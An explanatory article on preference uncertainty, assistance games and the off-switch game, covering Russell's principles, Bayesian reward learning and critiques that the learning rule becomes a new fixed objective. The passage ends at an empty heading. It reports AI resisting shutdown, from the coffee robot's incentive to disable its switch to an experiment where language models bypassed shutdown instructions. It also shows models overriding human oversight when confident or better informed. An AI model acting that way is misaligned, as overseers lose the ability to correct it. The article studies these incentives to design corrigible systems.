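# Whether uncertainty over objectives escapes the fixed-objective problem

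## Fixed objectives and the proposal to leave machines uncertain

Preference uncertainty is a way of designing artificial intelligence (AI). The machine's job is to bring about what people want, but its designers do not tell it what that is. It starts with a range of possibilities, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it observes how people behave. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is its best-known advocate and worked out much of its mathematics with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. They propose it as a solution to a weakness in the usual way of building AI, in which engineers write down a goal and the machine pursues it. Researchers disagree about whether it removes the weakness or moves it elsewhere.

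### The standard model

The ordinary way rests on an old account of rational action. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces it back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld added probability: a sensible person weighs each possible outcome by how likely it is. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions (someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, for instance) acts as if maximising the expected value of a numerical score, called utility. If $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $s$, and $U(s)$ is the utility of that outcome, the rational choice is

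$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s).$$

AI researchers adopted this as their working definition of intelligence. The machine may learn the probabilities and search for the best action by itself, but $U$ comes from outside. Russell calls this scheme the standard model in *Human Compatible* (2019): "We build optimizing machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go." Many other fields use it too. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists design policies to maximise welfare or profit. A fixed objective is a goal that people write into a machine once, and that the machine then takes as given and maximises.

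A fixed objective works well for chess because the game defines the goal, but driving has no built-in goal. A car with safety as its only goal would stay in the garage, and nobody can write down in advance exactly how much risk, delay and jolting a passenger will accept to arrive. The driving example comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's standard textbook, which Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. Most of the fourth edition still teaches methods that assume a known objective, but in the opening chapter Russell and Norvig write that the standard model is probably the wrong one in the long run.

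### What goes wrong with a fixed objective

Two separate things go wrong with a fixed objective, and the coffee example from Russell's 2017 talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* shows both. Suppose a robot has the objective "fetch the coffee", with a utility of 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not.

A stated goal leaves out other things that matter to the person who gives it. A person sent for coffee understands the request in light of everything else the two people care about, such as the other customers in the queue. A robot's utility function has no term for those customers. A maximiser will give up any amount of what its function omits for the smallest gain in what it includes. In an interview reproduced in GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, Russell gives the extreme case of a robot that kills everyone else in the shop to get the coffee before closing time and,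 by its own utility function, has done nothing wrong. A less dramatic but more convincing example is a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, and so does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

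Russell's example from technology already in use is the software that selects posts on social media. Companies set it to maximise clicks, and he argues that it learned to make its users' views more extreme, because people with extreme views click more predictably. He also connects this to the resurgence of fascism, a much larger claim that his argument does not depend on.

A machine that is certain of its goal also has a reason to resist correction. Suppose a robot is sent to fetch coffee, and there is one chance in ten that somebody will press its off switch before it gets back. Its expected score is 0.9 if the switch works and 1 if it disables the switch. No engineer has to program a wish to survive, because the incentive follows from the errand. As Russell often says, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a robot with a flawless objective would gain by disabling the switch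 if a person might press it by mistake.

Either defect alone might be tolerable. The field has mostly handled bad objectives in the laboratory by resetting the system, fixing the objective and trying again. If the system resists correction, people lose that remedy exactly when the goal is wrong and they most need to step in.

There is some evidence of such resistance in real systems. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models worked through a series of tasks after being warned that moving on to the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction and carried on. This behaviour matches what the coffee arithmetic predicts, although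 the experiment is not a clean test of the argument because nobody wrote an explicit utility function into these models.

### Russell's three principles

Russell's remedy keeps the maximising and removes the written goal. He sums it up in three principles:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the outset it is uncertain what those preferences are.
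3. Its information about them comes, ultimately, from what people do.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person would want their life, and the future generally, to be like. "Behaviour" includes choices, requests, commands, permissions and failures to act, and even the objects and institutions that people have made. The first principle rules out self-preservation as a goal in itself. The robot also does not take on human desires as its own. If someone stumbles towards the kettle every morning, that is good evidence that they want coffee, and the robot should make them coffee rather than crave it itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example and describes the robot as one that "always has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", although it has to learn what that reward is.

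Under these principles, the robot treats "fetch the coffee" as evidence of what the speaker wants. The request makes it likely that the speaker wants coffee, but the robot can infer very little from it about how the speaker would feel about a scene in the shop. A hand moving towards the off switch is also evidence of what a person wants, which is why Russell expects such a machine to let itself be switched off.

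For Russell, a machine that is uncertain about its objective differs from the standard model because it receives information about people's preferences while it is running. He accepts that a machine that can learn nothing more is back in the standard model, since expected utility already deals with uncertainty. If a robot gives equal probability to two utility functions, for example, it can maximise their average, which is a slightly odd fixed objective. When further evidence can arrive, however, asking, waiting and watching have a value that no single averaged function captures. The standard model remains as an extreme case, for tasks where people can state the objective completely and correctly.

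### The assistance game

The formal version is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the older technique of inferring what an agent is trying to maximise from a record of its actions.) *AssistanceZero* (2025) also credits Fern and colleagues, who studied a close relative under the name "hidden-goal" problems. The game has two players, a human $H$ and a robot $R$, and these ingredients:

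- $\mathcal{S}$, the possible states of the world;
- $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- $\Theta$, the set of possible reward parameters, where each $\theta$ in the set stands for one complete account of what the human wants;
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward, which is the same for both players;
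- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, a probability distribution over the starting state and the reward parameter;
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Play begins with a starting state and a $\theta$ drawn at random from $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step both see the current state, choose an action, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The optimal pair of strategies maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. The robot's strategy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen, so it must infer $\theta$ from the human's behaviour and not from the reward.

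Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the rules require neither. Economists study a similar relation between employer and employee, but an employee has interests of their own. Here the only source of trouble is that the human knows the objective and the robot does not. The basic game makes the strong assumption that there is one human, who knows exactly what they want and never changes their mind. Researchers have since relaxed some parts of this assumption.

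### How the machine learns

The robot's probabilities over $\theta$ before it has seen any evidence are its prior. After it sees the human take action $a$, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid \theta')\, P(\theta')}.$$

The result, $P(\theta \mid a)$, is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation. The observation model, $P(a \mid \theta)$, is the robot's assumption about how likely the human is to do $a$ if the human wants $\theta$.

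Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot's prior over $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Without evidence, its average $\theta$ is one half, so making 50 of each (worth 50) is better than making 90 of either (worth 45 in expectation). The robot assumes that the human makes two staples when $\theta$ is below one third, one of each when it is in the middle third, and two paperclips when it is higher. If the robot sees the human make two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and one third and its average $\theta$ falls to one sixth. Making 90 staples is then worth 75 in expectation, against 50 for the mixture.

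If the robot instead assumes that the human just takes the best immediate reward, two staples show only that $\theta$ is below one half. A human who understands this will sometimes pass up the best immediate reward. With $\theta$ at 0.49, two staples are worth 0.02 more than one of each, but they would lead the robot to make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person, when 50 of each would be worth 50. So the human does better to make one of each and accept the small loss. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a distinctive feature of assistance games is that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole strategy, including what the human would have done had $\theta$ been different.

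The example also shows that a prior can exclude preferences a person might have. The support of a prior is the set of preferences to which it gives nonzero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so a $\theta$ with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever the evidence. In the office-supplies game, every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 makes at least one of the two products worth having. A person who wants no more stationery is therefore outside the support, and the robot cannot learn this preference from anything the person does.

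Real people also make mistakes, and the observation model has to allow for them. Russell's example is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a computer program. He played a move that lost the game, and a machine that assumed perfect play would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. The usual remedy is to model the human as noisily rational, choosing better options more often but not always:

$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(a;\theta)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(a';\theta)/\beta\big)}.$$

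Here $Q(a;\theta)$ is the total value the human can expect after choosing $a$, if $\theta$ describes their preferences. The probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$, and $\beta$ measures how noisy the choice is. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the modelled human always picks the best option; as it grows without limit, all options become equally likely. Between these extremes, mistakes that lose more value are less likely. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces the rule, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality, to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. Dividing by $\beta$ follows *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Other papers, including *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), multiply by $\beta$, so a higher value in those papers means a more rational human.

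To see how much hangs on this number, go back to the errand and suppose the robot is unsure whether someone prefers tea or coffee, with the preferred drink worth one unit more. The person takes tea, once. The robot's new probability that the person prefers tea depends on both the prior and $\beta$:

| Assumed $\beta$ | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (rarely errs) | 98% | 86% |
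| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 4 (errs often) | 56% | 12% |

One cup of tea can leave the robot nearly sure of either answer. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows more generally that the more rational the robot assumes people to be, the fewer reward functions its posterior concentrates on and the more confidently it acts. This model of human rationality remains the usual choice when developers train language models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods for this training treat the rationality parameter as fixed.

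The prior and the observation model together make up the machine's learning rule, which determines what it concludes from any evidence. Designers have to supply this rule before the machine has observed anyone, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the resulting machine "still optimizes against a fixed model of human preferences". If a machine maximises human preferences as estimated by a learning rule it takes as given, does it escape the fixed-objective problem, or does the fixed learning rule recreate it?

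## Why a machine unsure of human preferences lets itself be switched off

The strongest formal argument for preference uncertainty concerns the off switch. A robot with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, gains by disabling its off switch, whether the objective is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small game to study when a robot unsure of its objective would prefer to leave the switch alone. They proved that the robot never has a reason to disable the switch if the human is rational, and then examined how much human error it would take to change that result.

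### The three moves of the off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, but its payoff is whatever the person's payoff turns out to be. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act straight away, bypassing the person (by disabling the switch, for instance). The payoff is $U$.
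- It can switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It can defer, which means telling the person what it proposes and waiting. If the person lets it go ahead, the payoff is $U$. If the person presses the switch, the payoff is 0.

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person lets the action go ahead when it is worth $U$. Deferring is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]$ on average. A robot that decides alone will act if the average value of the action is positive and switch itself off if it is negative, which is worth $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$. The incentive to defer is the difference:

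$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

A rational person lets the action go ahead exactly when $U$ is at least 0, so deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ or 0, its average is never less than $\mathbb{E}[U]$ or 0, and so $\Delta$ is never negative.

It is also easy to see when $\Delta$ is strictly positive. Compared with acting, deferring saves the harm that the person would have prevented. Compared with switching off, it keeps the benefit that the person would have allowed. $\Delta$ is the smaller of these two amounts:

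$$\Delta = \min\big\{\, P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0],\;\; P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0] \,\big\}.$$

Both are positive as soon as the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose the action is worth $+10$ with probability 0.6 and $-10$ with probability 0.4. Acting is worth $6 - 4 = 2$, so the robot would act if it couldn't defer. If it defers, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. Deferring is therefore better than acting by $\Delta = 6 - 2 = 4$.

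The argument works because the person's decision depends on $U$. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth half of 2, and the robot would do better to act. A coffee robot with a fixed objective learns no more about the coffee's value from a person pressing its switch than from lightning, because its utility function already settles that value. If the robot is instead uncertain about the person's preferences, the press is evidence about the quantity it is trying to maximise. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to get a similar result by adding terms to a known utility function, but the best they could achieve was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

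The theorem assumes that the person chooses correctly, knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and answers without any loss of utility, and that the robot hears the answer correctly. It also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, and that there is only one robot, one decision, and no other source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the last assumption an important limitation, since a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Later work has relaxed most of these assumptions.

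### How much human error deference can bear

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They think it would be reckless to let the child switch the car off, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether something has gone wrong.

The same trade-off appears in the numerical example. Let the person make the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is now worth

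$$0.6\,(1-e)(10) + 0.4\,e\,(-10) = 6 - 10e.$$

This equals the value of acting, 2, when $e$ is 0.4. The robot defers to someone who is wrong 30% of the time and bypasses someone who is wrong half the time. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, the robot is simply comparing two chances of being right: its own, if it acts, and the person's. A more confident robot therefore tolerates less error:

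| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a rational human | $\Delta$ | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | any error at all |

People do not make every mistake equally often, and some mistakes matter more than others. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the robot any belief about $U$ and the human any pattern of errors. They show that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the person chooses correctly in each case. Acting beats deferring when

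$$P(\text{good}) \times P(\text{veto} \mid \text{good}) \times \text{gain} \;>\; P(\text{bad}) \times P(\text{veto} \mid \text{bad}) \times \text{loss}.$$

The left side is the value lost when the person vetoes good actions, and the right side is the harm avoided when they veto bad ones. In the example, the robot has no reason to act alone when its supervisor never stops a good action, even if the supervisor lets many bad ones through. It does have a reason when a nervous supervisor stops every bad action but also stops more than two thirds of the good ones.

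To fit mistakes into standard game theory, Wängberg and colleagues model a fallible person as someone who sometimes maximises the opposite of their own utility. Benavoli and colleagues object that this is unrealistic, but that doesn't affect the calculation, because a person who picks the wrong one of two options makes the same choice as a utility minimiser. Their more serious objection is that the robot in this version never learns anything from the person's preferences.

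The original analysis of human error used a particular kind of belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the robot's belief about $U$ is Gaussian, a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For any such $U$ and any smooth function $\pi$, a standard identity gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U\,\pi(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)].$$

Subtracting what the robot could get alone, which is $\mu$ if $\mu$ is positive and 0 otherwise, leaves

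$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(\text{correction}).$$

A correction is any case in which the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on how much the action is worth, and the second is what it would lose if they came at random. In the first term, $\pi'$ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action when it is worth slightly more, so it is large when the person can tell good actions from bad ones in close cases. The variance $\sigma^2$ multiplies the first term, so the person's judgement is worth more to a robot that is less certain of the action's worth.

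When $\mu = 2$ and the human is rational, a robot whose belief has a standard deviation of 10 has an incentive of about 3.1 to defer, while one whose belief has a standard deviation of 1 has an incentive of less than 0.01. If the human is instead noisily rational with $\beta = 1$, the uncertain robot's incentive falls only slightly, to about 3.0, but the confident robot's falls to about $-0.2$, so it acts without asking.

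The pattern is less regular with two machines. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) let each machine hand its choice to a human. When each machine's best action does not depend on what the other does, both defer over a range of beliefs and levels of human rationality. When the machines think they may be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the best move depends on the opponent's, a machine in some cases defers more often as the human becomes less rational.

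### Machines that are certain, and machines that are too uncertain

The last row of the table is a special case of a general result. If the robot is sure that the action is worth 10, deferring is worth $10\pi$, which cannot be more than 10. If it is sure that the action is worth $-10$, deferring is worth $-10\pi$, which cannot be more than the 0 it gets by switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot certain of the action's value finds deferring optimal only if the human is rational, and even then deferring only ties with the robot's best alternative. If the human stops the good action 2% of the time, deferring lowers the robot's expected payoff by 0.2, which gives it a reason to disable the switch.

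Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, extends the point to longer-term goals. If an agent regards its objective as settled, the human power to overrule it is a lasting obstacle to that objective, even if the objective is benevolent. This holds only if the agent is also sure of its own competence, because an agent that knows exactly what people want but doubts its ability to bring it about can still gain from correction. Clark accepts that an agent truly uncertain of its objective instead has an incentive to let people overrule it, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and people are rational enough.

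A robot can also be certain and wrong. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) examine this by adding a stage in which the robot learns. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here the person's message is a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter they prefer in a risotto. They sometimes pick the worse of two similar options by mistake. The robot uses the comparisons to estimate the person's utility function, proposes a new recipe, then chooses whether to make it, stay with the old one, or let the person decide.

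With a rational person, the robot in this game never has a reason to avoid supervision. Benavoli and colleagues prove that with a fallible person, it will defer only if it represents its own uncertainty about the person's utility. A robot with a single best estimate assigns one utility to each recipe. If it lets a fallible person choose, the utility it expects is a weighted average of the two, with some weight on the recipe it thinks is worse, so it always prefers to choose for itself, even if its estimate is wrong.

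Benavoli and colleagues checked the result in 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn utility function and 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single most probable estimate never deferred, which follows from the proof. Three robots that kept a probability distribution deferred in some cases, and they made similar decisions even though two of them used rough approximations. That similarity is the more useful finding, because exact Bayesian calculation often takes too much computation and the simulations suggest that a rough version can be enough. Uncertainty is necessary for deference here but not sufficient, because an uncertain robot will still bypass a person whose judgement is poor enough.

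Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a company that sells robots to customers whose preferences vary. Each robot gets a noisy signal of what its customer wants. The company can strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by programming it to treat that signal as less reliable than it is, but the customer gets the most value when the robot is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants.

The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. A person with an off switch can reject a bad proposal, but a robot with a hundred possible errands and no idea which one the person wants will rarely propose a good one. That robot is safe to switch off but not very useful, and more complex decisions make it harder to build one that is both strongly deferential and useful.

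### When asking has a cost

In the original game, asking the human does not reduce the robot's utility. If it does, the robot should ask only when the loss is less than $\Delta$. In the numerical example, the robot will accept a loss of up to 4 when it is 60% confident, but only 0.1 when it is 99% confident. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results of the original game require feedback without any loss of utility.

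Benavoli and colleagues find that penalising communication also breaks the tie for a robot with no uncertainty, which then always avoids supervision, even if the human is perfectly rational. They advise people who want to keep their supervisory role not to penalise the robot for communicating. This advice may be hard to follow, since people usually want an assistant that does not constantly interrupt them.

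### When the machine knows something the human does not

In the original game, the person knows exactly what the action is worth. This is a strong assumption when the machine may have read every file on a computer before proposing to change one. Garber, Russell and colleagues let the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, and found that the machine can have a reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human.

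In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine does not. The machine has some code to do the job and knows whether it is legacy or modern, which the person does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
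| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person cannot tell which code it has. A person with version 1.0 expects $-1$ on average and says no, while a person with version 2.0 expects 2 on average and says yes. The overall average is 1. The pair does better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows the code is modern whenever the machine asks, and the average rises to 7/4, which is higher than with any other pair of strategies.

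The machine can always defer to a human who has all of its information, and it never needs to defer if it has all of the human's. Between these cases, Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the machine asks about both kinds of code when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When the human can see the whole number, the machine's best plan is to run one kind of code without asking. Letting the machine send a limited number of messages can also make it defer less.

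One could argue that nothing has gone wrong in these games, since the machine bypasses the human for the human's own benefit, as measured by the payoffs. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs may leave out some of what people care about, in which case a machine that avoids the switch to raise its score is a real concern. The problem is greatest for machines that know more than they can explain. It also disappears if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, because there is then an optimal plan in which it always defers to the human.

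Private knowledge can also lead to harm when the two sides fail to coordinate. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. If the robot pulls an item from the top shelf quickly, the stack will probably fall into the aisle. The operator cannot see the sensor data and puts the chance of a hidden hazard at 30%. The retrieval is worth 430 if the rack is sound and $-840$ if it is not, so the operator expects an average payoff of 49 and would approve it if asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100. The robot predicts that asking would change nothing, so it retrieves the item without asking and brings down the stack.

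If both sides understood a question to mean danger, the operator would stop the retrieval, and asking would be worthwhile despite its downside. Tong shows that this understanding can develop over repeated rounds, as the operator sees what happens and learns what the robot's questions mean. The failure arises partly because this robot can only act or ask, while the robot in the original game could also switch itself off.

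### When the answer may be misleading

Even a well-informed person may give an answer that does not match what they want. They may be lying, deceiving themselves or speaking over a bad line. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a little of this unreliability can stop a machine from deferring. It uses Russell's story of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice.

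In Russell's version, Rob thinks that the booking could be worth anything from $-40$ to 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. Neth makes Rob more optimistic, with a range from $-10$ to 90. Booking is now worth 40, and asking is worth only slightly more, at 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, the value of asking becomes

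$$0.9\,(1-\epsilon)(45) + 0.1\,\epsilon\,(-5) = 40.5 - 41\epsilon.$$

This falls below 40 once $\epsilon$ passes about 1.2%. The same calculation for Russell's range gives a limit of about 31%, so the result depends heavily on Rob's initial beliefs. At any error rate above zero, Rob stops deferring if its initial confidence is high enough.

Neth also separates learning from deferring, which the original proof treats together. A machine that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule never loses by hearing free information before it decides. Deferring also requires the machine to do what the person says. If 2% of answers are misleading, the optimistic Rob would be willing to hear Alice's answer but would then book the hotel whatever she said. After a "no", Rob still thinks there is about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and if she did, she would probably like it a lot,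 so booking has a positive expected value.

Some machines might choose not to learn from humans. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never hurts, but his theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update correctly. Neth points out that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally avoid information because it might be misleading. An agent that suspects it may update incorrectly can also rationally avoid information. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine would have good reason for this suspicion.

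One reply is that Rob is right to ignore an unreliable answer when it is already confident, just as the car is right to ignore the toddler. In Neth's example, asking was worth only 0.5 more than booking to begin with, so little is lost by Rob's own estimate. But that estimate depends on Rob's prior. Designers turned to preference uncertainty because they could not be sure of specifying the right objective, and Neth sees no reason to think the right prior over preferences would be any easier to specify. If answers can mislead, a machine with a strange prior may ignore a person trying to stop it, for reasons that are sound given that prior.

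## The objection that a prior and a human model make one fixed objective

Every off-switch result depends on the robot's prior and on its model of human choice, and designers have to supply both. Critics of preference uncertainty argue that the two together amount to a new fixed objective. Their argument has four steps:

1. A machine that is uncertain about human preferences and updates by Bayes' rule maximises one fixed function of histories, where a history is the full record of what the machine does and observes.
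2. Designers choose that function once, by choosing the learning rule, and no evidence revises it.
3. A machine protects whatever it maximises.
4. So the original problem returns one level up. If the designers get the learning rule wrong, the machine pursues the wrong thing and has a reason to stop them from correcting it.

Step 1 is mathematics and is easy to check. Step 3 is much harder to establish.

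### How many possible objectives become one

Suppose that the robot can learn nothing more about what people want. It gives each reward parameter $\theta$ a probability $P(\theta)$, and a plan $\pi$ has an expected total reward of $J_\theta(\pi)$ if $\theta$ is right. The best plan maximises the average of $J_\theta(\pi)$ over all the possible values of $\theta$. Expected total reward is a weighted sum of individual rewards, so it makes no difference whether the robot averages over $\theta$ at the end or averages the reward functions at the start:

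$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,J_\theta(\pi) = J_{\bar R}(\pi), \qquad \bar R = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,R(\cdot\,;\theta).$$

The robot therefore behaves exactly like one that knows its reward function to be $\bar R$. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts the proof of this result from a 2007 paper by Ramachandran and Amir. In *Moral uncertainty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine whose correct utility function is $U_1$ or $U_2$, depending on a coin toss. If the machine can never find out how the coin landed, it acts as if its utility function were $0.5\,U_1 + 0.5\,U_2$.

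This no longer works when the robot can learn, because $\bar R$ assigns no value to learning which $\theta$ is right. For this reason, the LessWrong post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* suggests that safety researchers focus less on how uncertain a machine is and more on how much it expects its probabilities to change.

A learning robot still maximises a single function, but it is a function of whole histories. Let $R(h;\theta)$ be the total reward of history $h$ if $\theta$ is right. The value of a plan is

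$$V(\pi) = \sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \theta)\, R(h;\theta).$$

Bayes' rule allows us to replace $P(\theta)\,P(h \mid \pi,\theta)$ with $P(h \mid \pi)\,P(\theta \mid h)$, which gives

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, G(h), \qquad G(h) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, R(h;\theta).$$

$G(h)$ is the reward of a history, averaged over the posterior the robot would hold at the end of it. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates why the timing matters with a drone that can deliver a sandwich properly only if it judges each action by the utility function it will have afterwards. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines the same function as $G$ for any process that turns a history into probabilities over reward functions.

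$G$ does not depend on the robot's plan. The probability of a history is a product of factors for the robot's choices, the laws of physics, and what the robot observes. The robot chooses based on what it has seen, so the factors for its choices are the same whatever $\theta$ is, and they cancel when it applies Bayes' rule. The factors for the laws of physics also cancel. This leaves the prior and the observation model, which together are the learning rule.

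There is one exception, because the derivation assumes that people respond to what the robot has done. If they could read its program and chose their signals to suit it, the meaning of an answer, and therefore $G$, would depend on the robot's plan.

### A robot that serves coffee or tea

A robot has to bring a visitor a drink. Its prior assigns a probability of 0.6 to the visitor wanting coffee and 0.4 to the visitor wanting tea. The right drink is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. The robot may ask once before it serves, but asking subtracts 0.1 from that value. According to its observation model, visitors name the drink they want 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time.

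If the robot guesses, it should serve coffee, which is worth 0.60. Asking and then serving whatever the visitor names is right 90% of the time and is worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.80$, so the robot asks.

$G$ leads to the same decision. The probability that the visitor wants coffee rises to $0.54/0.58$, or 93%, if they say "coffee", and the probability that they want tea rises to $0.36/0.42$, or 86%, if they say "tea". Subtracting the penalty for asking the question gives most of the table. The last two rows also assume that the designers allowed for a very small chance, equal for coffee drinkers and tea drinkers, that a visitor says something that is not on the menu.

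| History | $G$ |
|---|---|
| Serves coffee without asking | 0.60 |
| Serves tea without asking | 0.40 |
| Serves water without asking | 0 |
| Asks, hears "coffee", serves coffee | 0.83 |
| Asks, hears "coffee", serves tea | −0.03 |
| Asks, hears "tea", serves tea | 0.76 |
| Asks, hears "tea", serves coffee | 0.04 |
| Asks, hears "water", serves coffee | 0.50 |
| Asks, hears "water", serves water | −0.10 |

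The robot expects to hear "coffee" 58% of the time and "tea" 42% of the time, so asking is worth $0.58 \times 0.83 + 0.42 \times 0.76$, which is again 0.80. An ordinary robot that had this table as its utility function and the same expectations about what visitors say would ask the same question and serve the same drinks.

Suppose that the visitor wants water. Serving water is never worth more than 0 to the robot. Either coffee or tea always has a posterior probability of at least one half, so serving the likelier of the two always scores at least 0.5 more than serving water. The robot will therefore never bring water, even if the visitor repeatedly asks for it and pushes the cup away. The robot scores the outcome at 0.50, but it is worth $-0.10$ to the visitor, who has had to answer a question and still has the wrong drink.

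A slightly different prior would have avoided this. Suppose the designers had given water a probability of 1% and assumed that wrong answers were split evenly between the other two drinks. Hearing "water" once would raise its probability to 15%, and hearing it twice, to 77%.

The learning rule also determines what the robot has reason to investigate. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the rule makes the value of cake depend on whether Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy. That robot has reason to study the assassination but not to ask people whether they like cake.

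### Who makes the objection

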